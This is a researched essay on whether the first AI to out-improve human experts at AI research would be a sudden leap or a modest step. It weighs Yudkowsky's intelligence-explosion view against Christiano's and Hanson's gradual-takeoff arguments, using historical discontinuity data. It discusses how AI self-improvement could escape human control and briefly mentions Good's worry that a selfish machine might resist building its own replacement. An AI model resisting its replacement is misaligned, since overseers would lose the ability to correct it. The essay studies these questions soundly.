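# Would the first AI to improve itself faster than human experts be a sudden jump or a small step?

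## What would it mean for a system to improve itself faster than experts can?

Human experts improve AI systems by finding changes such as a cheaper way to train them, cleaner data, or a fix for a bug that everyone had missed. In recursive self-improvement, an idea that dates from the 1960s, an AI system does this work on itself, and the improved system then does the next round. Such a system might one day find improvements faster than human experts can, and researchers still disagree about what would happen then. Some expect an abrupt leap in ability. Others expect the first such system to be only a small, unimpressive advance on its predecessor, but think it could still matter a great deal.

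### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The argument for a leap comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough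 to tell us how to keep it under control". Shorter quotations drop this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

Good starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so on his account its arrival would be impressive. But his conclusion depends on only one of the machine's abilities. A program could be better than engineers at designing programs while remaining mediocre at law or conversation, and the process he described could begin there. Turchin (2018) argues in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that self-improvement might start in a system that is much better at writing code than at other tasks, well before any system has general human ability.

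Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because his premises do not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take to find. J. S. Hall points out that if people are clever enough to build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another equal, but it does not follow that either could keep improving itself without limit. Much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

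In Good's 1965 argument, each machine designs a successor. Good (1962) had worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later became the best-known advocate of the explosion view, built his account around self-modification. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: seed AI* (1999), he claimed the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* gives the usual picture, in which the program starts with very little intelligence and reaches or passes the human level over many rounds of rewriting.

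*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the stages in between. At first the AI can do no more to its own code than an optimising compiler can (a compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions). Next it understands and improves a few of its components, but not enough to speed up the project. It then takes over a significant share of the work, though progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. Later it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Finally, it matches and then surpasses them. Yudkowsky warned that humans would dominate the early stages and that nobody should count on a runaway process starting from an unintelligent core.

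In Yudkowsky's view, a domino effect could make the later stages dramatic. One improvement may lead to a few more and then stop, or it may lead to enough of them to keep the chain going without human help. Which of these happens depends little on the size of the first improvement. He added that nobody knew at what point the chain would sustain itself or how fast things would move after that.

### Three kinds of improvement

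The phrase "AI that improves AI" covers at least three situations. The most familiar is AI that helps people build AI. An engineer asks a coding agent to speed up part of the software that trains a model, then checks and adopts the result. The next model arrives sooner, but the agent has not changed. This is now routine. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a May 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company adopted. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who in October 2025 described this stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

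A program can also improve its own performance. AlphaGo Zero, built by the company DeepMind in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned without using any human games. It played itself millions of times and within days beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's best players. This process involved feedback, because as the program improved, its opponent improved too. But DeepMind had written the rules for turning games into better play, and those rules did not change.

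More rarely, a program changes its own improvement procedure, the part that finds and tests changes. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, used rules of thumb to discover things and could apply those rules to one another. When it found a better rule for finding rules, it used that rule in its next search. The results were interesting and disputed, and they did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

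Yudkowsky divides self-improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has hardly changed in that time. He calls this weak self-improvement, and calls self-improvement strong when gains in the material also make the improver more capable. Turchin makes a similar distinction, using "meta-improving" to mean an increase in an agent's ability to improve itself.

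A program can improve its own code without belonging to the strong class. Compilers can optimise themselves, but Turchin estimates that the gain levels off at around 20 percent. The optimised compiler runs faster but applies the same optimisations as before, so a second pass adds almost nothing.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Whether AI already improves itself depends on the answer. A single model, considered apart from its engineers, may do little to improve itself. But a whole company, including its staff, its computers and the models they use every day, has been improving itself for years. AI's share of that work changes over time.

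### Faster than whom?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined crossover as the point beyond which a system's own actions, rather than the work of others, mainly drive its further improvement. Here, crossover means the point at which AI contributes more to its own further improvement than human researchers do.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, uses an example to show how demanding this is. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its employees also search the web, for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 percent of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of that time, so Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback loop. Google would reach crossover only if its products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove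 their cars and did everything else their work depends on. A 10 percent gain across all those products might then make the employees nearly 10 percent more productive.

Crossover also describes AI's share of total improvement. If AI supplies half of all improvement, human researchers keep working as before, and the two contributions add up, then progress runs at twice the speed the humans would manage alone. Doubling the pace of a field is a large effect, but it is nowhere near an explosion.

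"Faster than human experts" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which experts. If contributions simply add up, an AI that outpaces one good researcher gives a laboratory of a thousand the equivalent of roughly one more researcher. An AI that outpaces the whole laboratory at least doubles its output and gives it a serious lead over its rivals. An AI that outpaces the field contributes more than all laboratories and universities combined. AI could reach these thresholds years apart.

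Copying might bring them closer together, since whoever has one such program can run as many copies as their computers allow. But *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a slightly worse program will usually have come earlier and will already be running in many copies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-like breadth of ability.) The new copies then replace almost equally good ones, so the total rises only a little.

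How soon and how abruptly a project reaches runaway growth also depends on how much it relies on the outside world. *Superintelligence 6* compares two imaginary projects that each start at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all its own inputs, so it begins at crossover. The other draws mostly on the world's work and does not reach crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. The self-sufficient project reaches runaway growth far sooner and more abruptly. A laboratory that relies on published research, purchased chips and other people's software looks more like the second project.

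### Steps, speed and consequences

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate a single advance covers. For example, in one long-running record of computer chess ratings, an advance in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a moderate discontinuity covers 10 to 100 years and a large one at least 100. The measure requires judgement about how the old trend would have continued.

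It also excludes things that are merely first. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new model, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in one step but uninteresting. The same caution applies to "the first AI to outpace human experts". Wherever people draw the line, some system will be the first to cross it, and it may be only slightly better than the one that fell just short.

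A process can move very fast without any discontinuity. Suppose a system improves by a tenth in each round, the first round takes 100 days, and each later round takes a tenth less time than the one before. Thirty rounds then take about 960 days. More than eleven of them fall in the last 100 days, when the system's ability roughly triples. That much progress would have taken over three years at the original rate, yet no single round improves the system by more than a tenth. One writer has compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though every point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. AI Impacts grants that a strong enough feedback loop could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, but doubts that AI will produce one, because feedback loops are common and very few have that effect.

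"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Other people use these words differently, so it is safer to state a duration. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects slightly worse systems to precede any very powerful one, and the takeoff he calls "slow" would last only a few years.

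The consequences of an advance are a separate matter from its size or speed. AlphaGo Zero improved astonishingly fast, but only at Go. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never made a profit carrying passengers. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew only a few hundred feet, at about the speed of a good ocean liner, but sixteen years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Nuclear weapons were both startling when they arrived and enormously consequential, while most new versions of most products are neither.

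An AI of the *Great Eastern* type would amaze people by redesigning itself once, then run out of changes worth making. An AI of the Wright type would find improvements a few percent faster than the best human team but would otherwise be unremarkable. Its successor would be slightly faster again, and the consequences would depend on how long this continued. People comparing the two types on the day of release would probably mistake the first for the more important one. The Wright type would seem unimpressive only in comparison with the previous system, which may itself have been extraordinary.

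### What goes into AI progress

A system could outpace experts at research without controlling everything that progress depends on, which includes algorithms, compute, research labour and data. Algorithms are the methods developers use to train and run models. Training compute is the computing power used to produce the final model, and experiment compute is the computing power researchers use beforehand to test their ideas. Research labour is the work of thinking up those ideas, writing the code and interpreting the results, whether people or machines do it. Data is the text, code, games or marked exercises a model learns from.

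Better algorithms can substitute for more hardware. An algorithm that reaches the same ability with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Researchers therefore often speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory that doubles both its hardware and the efficiency of its algorithms has four times the effective compute.

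AI that does research adds most directly to labour. AI Impacts expects that searching for a good design takes much more computation than training one system, and that training takes much more than running it. A developer with enough hardware to train an AI researcher could then run many copies of it, so labour would suddenly be plentiful. The compute available for experiments would not grow with it. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 percent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, which would take a home computer about a day. A thousand copies of an AI researcher could quickly suggest a thousand such changes, but testing them all on that computer would take nearly three years.

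## Why might the first such system look unimpressive?

A slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds it first. If AI follows this pattern, the first system to outpace human experts at improving AI will have a predecessor that was nearly as good. The new system will look like a modest upgrade to people who have spent months working with that predecessor.

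### The worse version comes first

The best-known version of this argument is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one. That alone settles little, because a precursor may not have much effect. For example, a lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction does not explode. Christiano therefore also claims that the slightly worse AI would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better one. He thinks the history of technology supports both claims, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

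He also gives a reason to build the worse version. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and then collected six months of enormous profits. With many groups looking for such opportunities, someone makes each small improvement as soon as it is profitable, so years of improvements don't build up and arrive all at once.

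By the same reasoning, Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre system would find some of the easier changes, and its developers would adopt them. By the time a system outpaced the best human researchers, earlier systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements, so it would have fewer of them left to make quickly.

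But we can't infer from the order of events how long each stage lasts. Commenting on the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour. Christiano's argument requires this stage to last long enough for developers to use the mediocre system and for rivals to catch up, so his point about money matters more than his point about order.

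Christiano considered several reasons why AI might be an exception, and thought the best was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If the last AI before the powerful one resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use to anyone and its successor would come as a shock. He replied that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will train every generation of AI to be useful.

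Another candidate is a "universality" threshold, beyond which a system could learn practically anything given enough time. Christiano argues that if universality is so helpful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. He also expects the time needed to deploy AI across the economy to fall gradually, from long for current systems to short for very powerful ones. These arguments make a gradual path plausible, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

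### Four years before one

Under Christiano's proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He similarly expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, annual growth goes from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

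Under this test, a takeoff can count as fast even if growth passes through intermediate values on the way. Suppose annual growth doubles every year, from 3 percent to 6, 12, 24 and 48. Output more than doubles over the last four of those years, before it has doubled in any single year, so this is a slow takeoff. Now suppose growth quadruples every year, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192. Counting in calendar years, output almost triples in the last year but rises by only about three quarters over the four years before it (including one more at 3 percent), so this is a fast takeoff.

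World output is an indirect measure of progress inside a laboratory. AI could contribute more than people do to AI research while regulation, habit and slow purchasing kept it out of most of the economy. The world-output test therefore measures the speed of the wider change, and a takeoff could pass or fail it whether AI overtook people in AI research by a sudden jump or a small step.

### Passing the halfway mark

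A simple calculation shows why crossover might pass without anyone noticing. In it, human researchers contribute a constant 1, while AI's contribution starts at 0.25 and doubles with each generation of systems. If the pace of research is the sum of the two, it rises as follows.

| AI's contribution | Total pace | AI's share | Months to do what humans alone do in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% | 9.6 |
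| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 2.4 |

Crossover comes when AI's contribution reaches 1, equal to the human contribution, and the pace of research rises gradually through that point. As AI's contribution doubles from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2, the time needed for a year's worth of human work falls from eight months to six and then to four. Smaller improvements don't cause a jump either. If AI's contribution is *a*, the total pace is 1 + *a*, and a small percentage rise in *a* lifts the pace by that percentage multiplied by AI's share, *a*/(1 + *a*). A 10 percent rise in AI's contribution therefore speeds research up by about 2 percent when that contribution is 0.25, by 5 percent at crossover and by 8 percent when it is 4.

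This calculation can't show that the steps will be small, because it assumes that the AI contribution only doubles with each release. If one release raised the contribution from 0.25 to 4, the pace would jump from 1.25 to 5 and everybody would notice. The calculation shows only that passing the crossover point has no effect of its own. The case for small steps has to come from Christiano's argument about worse versions.

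It also assumes that the contributions of people and AI add up, as they would if each worked on separate problems. If they often find the same improvement, their combined contribution is smaller than the sum of the two. If each depends on the other, for example because people must approve every experiment that AI designs, AI may have little effect until it can approve them too. That dependence makes it unclear how much of the progress is due to each.

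### The boring picture

In Yudkowsky's domino effect, each improvement leads to an average of *k* further improvements, and the process keeps going only if *k* is above one. An AI that raised *k* from just below one to just above it might set off an explosion even if it were only slightly better than its predecessor.

Christiano disputed this in 2022, in a reply to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, colleagues of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The piece defended the institute's long interest in the subject. Soares and Bensinger wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly improve until it left people far behind, not that someone would build a seed AI. They still considered that conclusion correct, but conceded that people might "fumble their way to AGI" that could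 do remarkable things before it did much to improve itself.

Christiano agreed that AI would eventually improve itself, but thought others were wrong about how. In what he called the boring picture, improving AI is one of many jobs, and AI will become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as at other jobs. He guessed that AI would become superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of other tasks before it became superhuman at improving AI. He expected machines to take over some parts of AI research while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years. He also expected firms to share many of the improvements, as they share research now.

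In this view, *k* is above one well before takeoff, because discoveries already help people make more discoveries. During takeoff, the process speeds up. If *k* is 1.1, each round of improvements is a tenth larger than the last, so the size of a round doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about seven years if each round lasts a year, or about a week if each lasts a day. AI would shorten the rounds gradually, so Christiano thinks one can forecast the speed of takeoff by measuring how fast AI improves while people still do most of the work.

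He expects that by the time AI is doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a trillion as his middle estimate. If human and AI contributions add, the pace doubles at crossover. People would then have been using very capable AI for some time before the first system past that point arrived, which is a large part of why it might look unimpressive. He also expects any single important innovation in applying large models to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

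The timing is the least certain part. Christiano's evidence in 2022 was that AI systems learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people, and seemed likely to reach human level at programming at about the same time as in other areas. If AI became far better at programming and research than at everything else, crossover might come before the wider economy had changed much. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes superhuman coding assistants and an abrupt change in engineering and research jobs, yet concludes, much like Christiano, that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Soares answered that he expected sudden shifts because of what happened between chimpanzees and humans, and that his view did not depend on feedback passing one.

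### Hanson's many small lumps

The economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would be gradual and widely shared ten years before Christiano's essay. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), a blog debate, he proposed studying AI with the tools economists use to study innovation and growth. Yudkowsky thought nothing since the origin of life was comparable to a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that things which differ in most respects can still be alike in the respect that matters. For example, a hammer is about as hard to carry as any other object of the same weight and volume. He thought earlier technologies were similar enough to AI to be informative about how innovations add up.

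After a Go program's success, Hanson restated his case in *How different AGI software*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that some innovations bring far more gain for the effort than others, but these are rare, and most of the value comes from many small ones. A small, secretive team can therefore pull ahead with a single product, but a nation's prosperity depends on the combined work of a great many teams, and it would lose heavily by cutting itself off from everyone else's ideas. He thinks an AI with human-level competence across nearly all economically important mental work would be more like a nation than a product.

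If an economy has a hundred equal sectors and one innovation doubles output in one of them, total output rises by 1 percent. Hanson told Open Philanthropy (2016) that intelligence is probably divided up in a similar way, so an insight in one area would not immediately give an AI an advantage in many others. He gave the example of Google, whose software advances won it a strong position in its own industry but were small compared with the world economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, while organisms and industries advance through "lots of little things".

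A reader commenting on the *Overcoming Bias* post gave the example of a program that had recently beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game, after gaining about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest were small. This fits Hanson's account, although two of the many changes supplied about 40 percent of the gain.

Hanson was arguing mainly against what he calls a local explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in the design of its AI and then grows quickly (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that this would require an advance that is very lumpy, meaning that it brings a large gain at once, that improves abilities broadly, and that stays secret within one project for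 a long time. Hanson considers each condition rare and the combination rarer still. If each were true of one advance in ten, and they were independent, all three would be true of one in a thousand. They are probably not independent, since a team that found a large and broadly useful improvement would have more reason than most to keep it secret.

Even if Hanson is right, progress could still be very fast. Christiano points out that Hanson's own book *The Age of Em* speculates about AI systems that double their productivity within weeks. Hanson claims that many groups would speed up together. He has also said he would change his mind if a formal dataset of software projects showed that AI innovations were lumpier and more general than others.

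### A century of progress in one step

Hanson and Christiano both rely on a belief about how technology normally develops. To check how often it develops in jumps, AI Impacts assembled 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Suppose progress had been running at two units a year, and a record of 600 units was followed five years later by a record of 800. By its measure, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

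Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Some of the earlier trends were so uneven that almost any new point might look surprising, so the researchers also judged by eye which jumps clearly broke with the past. By this stricter standard, 12 trends had a jump of more than a century. Ten events caused these jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

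| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 230 |
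| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 140 |

Several of these advances were impressive on one measure and much less so on others. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it wore out its barrels and could hit nothing smaller than a city. AI Impacts could not find clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

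More generally, Grace found that jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of the work. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This favours Christiano's view, because AI companies care directly about how much research their systems can do. The study's two AI records, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jumps that large, but two records are very few and the image record covered only a short period.

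The jumps in the record for crossing the Atlantic are less reassuring. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but this had no effect on the record until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, they crossed at about four times the average speed of the record-holding liner, and more than a decade of steady improvement showed up in the record in one day. Missiles caused the same kind of jump in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast, and the first one to get across was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

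Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

The figure of 400 years for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ships had grown by a steady amount or a steady percentage each year. Warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for large ships, had been growing at an accelerating rate, and including that acceleration in the forecast shrinks the jump to between 11 and 13 years. Similarly, if AI were already speeding up its own development, a step that looked enormous compared with the previous decade's progress might be about what one would expect from the previous year's.

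These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers searched for likely examples and asked others to suggest some. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it followed no formal procedure and that the sample probably leans heavily towards large discontinuities. The 32 percent of trends with a clear jump of over a century is therefore a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up covering 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of them. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the author suspected was still too high.

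We want to know how likely AI is to reach the level of the best human researchers in the middle of a jump, which is different from the chance that a particular trend ever jumps. The share of progress that came from jumps is a closer guide. In Grace's data, large, clear jumps happened only about once per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. A level picked at random would therefore have had roughly a one in seven chance of falling inside one. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, given how the researchers chose their cases, but still too high to ignore.

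### The last ingredient

Christiano's argument is weakest where AI lacks one necessary thing that does not come in degrees. Suppose AI research has ten stages that take people equal amounts of time, and AI takes over one stage after another, doing each a hundred times as fast. After five stages, the overall pace has roughly doubled. After nine, it is only about nine times the original, because the remaining human stage takes up nearly all the time. When AI takes over the tenth stage, the pace jumps to a hundred times the original.

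The leap disappears if AI learns the tenth stage gradually. When AI can do that stage at twice human speed, the overall pace is about 17 times the human pace. At four times human speed it is about 29 times, and at ten times human speed about 53. Christiano's view depends on something like this gradual path. On either path, though, the pace first doubles at the fifth stage, without any dramatic change, so the first system to contribute as much as people do could look ordinary even if a large, sudden jump lay ahead.

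His argument would be weaker if every stage depended on the same missing ability. Suppose AI could do each part of a researcher's job for an hour but lost track of projects that lasted months. Fixing this would improve all ten stages together, and the first system with the fix might go from helping the laboratory to outpacing it. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a precursor with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's ability.

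Even when an ability improves gradually, its effects can rise steeply. If a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish fewer than 1 project in 100. At 99 percent it will finish 37, and at 99.9 percent it will finish 90. Developers would see the intermediate systems if they released, or at least tested, new versions often enough.

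Christiano thinks that a single missing "secret sauce" has been uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications so far have depended relatively little on key insights. He may well be right about the methods that large companies are already pursuing, where rivals compete for every small gain. But competition can only smooth out progress that competitors are trying to make, so a small group working on an approach that everyone else had dismissed could build up years of improvement before anyone outside saw the result.

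## Why might it arrive as a sudden jump instead?

Christiano and Hanson both reason from how technology has developed so far. Yudkowsky objects that humans did all of that development, and he thinks their record is a poor guide to what happens once the inventor can redesign itself. He made this case in his 2008 debate with Hanson (Hanson and Yudkowsky) and restated it at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

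### When the improver improves

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone with a $100 bond paying 10 percent a year will collect $500 over fifty years if they spend the interest, but will end up with about $11,700 if they use it to buy more bonds. When the interest is spent, the total collected rises by a fixed amount each year, *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the rate. When it is reinvested, growth depends on how much there already is, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially.

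Human knowledge has compounded like the reinvested bond, but only in Yudkowsky's weak sense, because people haven't used it to build better brains. An AI could improve itself by moving to more hardware or rewriting its own algorithms. Its rate of progress would then depend on its own earlier work in a way that no human engineer's ever has.

A steady trend produced by researchers of constant ability is little guide to what would happen if their ability rose with the trend. Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer chips. Suppose engineers double chip speed every 18 months, and then AI researchers that run on those chips take over the work. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, and any number of doublings would fit into three years. He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips,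 and physical limits would stop the doublings early.

Critics replied that chip engineers already use computers, so the loop has been running for decades. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a test of how much this matters: how much would Intel's progress slow down if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018? The smaller the change, the less computers contribute to their own improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic*, another post from the debate, asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could improve.

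More recent writers often treat self-improvement as a matter of degree. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it, so AI's share could grow slowly. Yudkowsky is right that humans haven't redesigned the human brain, but that doesn't mean AI will take over its own improvement in one step.

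Yudkowsky also argues that the change would be abrupt because a process that feeds on its own output should either stall or accelerate rapidly. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises this as "flatline, or FOOM". The process would stall, for example, if the gain from research were the natural logarithm of the effort. In that case, 1,000 units of effort would yield about 6.91 units of improvement, and adding those to the effort and trying again would still yield about 6.91. Yudkowsky thinks steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns to fall within a narrow range, which he compares to a keyhole.

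The range of conditions that would produce gradual growth may be wider than *Hard Takeoff* suggests. One reader pointed out that *m* in the equation can take any value, so no line separates slow growth from fast. Doubling times between one second and one century span about nine and a half powers of ten. Those between a month and ten years span about two, or roughly a fifth of the range. The rate also won't be random. Another reader noted that people will do the early work on any such AI and will keep supplying its parts for some time, which ties its initial pace to theirs.

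### The fifty-seventh layer

On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. His team had built a pile from layers of uranium and graphite. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms and release more. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the reproduction factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach one between layers 56 and 57. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells the story because the two layers were so alike.

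With layer 57 in place and the last control rod drawn far enough out, the pile's *k* was 1.0006. Suppose that pile and another with a *k* of 0.9994 each start with 1,000 neutrons. After 1,000 generations the difference is still small, with about 1,800 neutrons in the first and 550 in the second. After 10,000 generations, the first has about 400,000 and the second has two or three. A difference of roughly a tenth of one percent in *k* determines whether the reaction grows or dies out.

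The first nuclear chain reaction is the best-known image of a sudden takeoff, but it fits a small step with large consequences just as well. One more layer of bricks took the pile past the threshold, and the reaction that day produced about half a watt. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might likewise be a minor release that seemed unremarkable to its users.

The chains in a pile also grow much larger as it nears the threshold. Stray neutrons keep starting new chains, and when *k* is below one, an average chain contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Each time Fermi's team pulled the rod out a little further, the reading climbed and then levelled off at a higher point. If AI research worked this way, with people starting each chain of improvements, a system just short of the threshold would already multiply their work many times over.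 Developers would notice that, provided they approached the threshold in small steps and gave the chains time to run.

The pile took two minutes to double its output because each round of the reaction had to wait for the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that come out late, after the fragments of the atom have decayed further. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. This dependence on delayed neutrons matters for Christiano's claim that *k* in research is already above one.

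Yudkowsky thinks the world economy resembles the slow pile. Its gains produce further gains, but only after a delay, such as the time it takes to build a factory. An AI that could keep improving through immediate changes, such as rewriting its code or renting more computers, would not have to wait. So *k* could rise slowly for years, and the pace could still change abruptly once the slow contributions were no longer necessary. Christiano expects the rounds of improvement to shorten gradually from years to days, whereas on Yudkowsky's account they might do so almost at once.

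How far any of this carries over to AI is doubtful, as Yudkowsky himself says. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, and points out that a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, whereas one neutron is much like another. The commenter on *Recursion, Magic* added that neutrons have no choice about what they do next, while office workers with better tools mostly don't use them to make better tools. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* observed that Fermi's theory was precise enough to predict the layer at which the pile would become self-sustaining. Nobody has such a theory for AI. The pile proves that feedback can turn a tiny change into a huge one, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is near a point where that would happen.

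### How good would it have to be?

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with a much less capable machine than Good's, which was far beyond any human. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, through trial and error on something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human computer scientists have far better ideas but try far fewer of them. An AI might fall between the two, with worse ideas than a good researcher's but many more of them, and it could use each success in its next search. Natural selection lacked that advantage because early humans did not design later ones.

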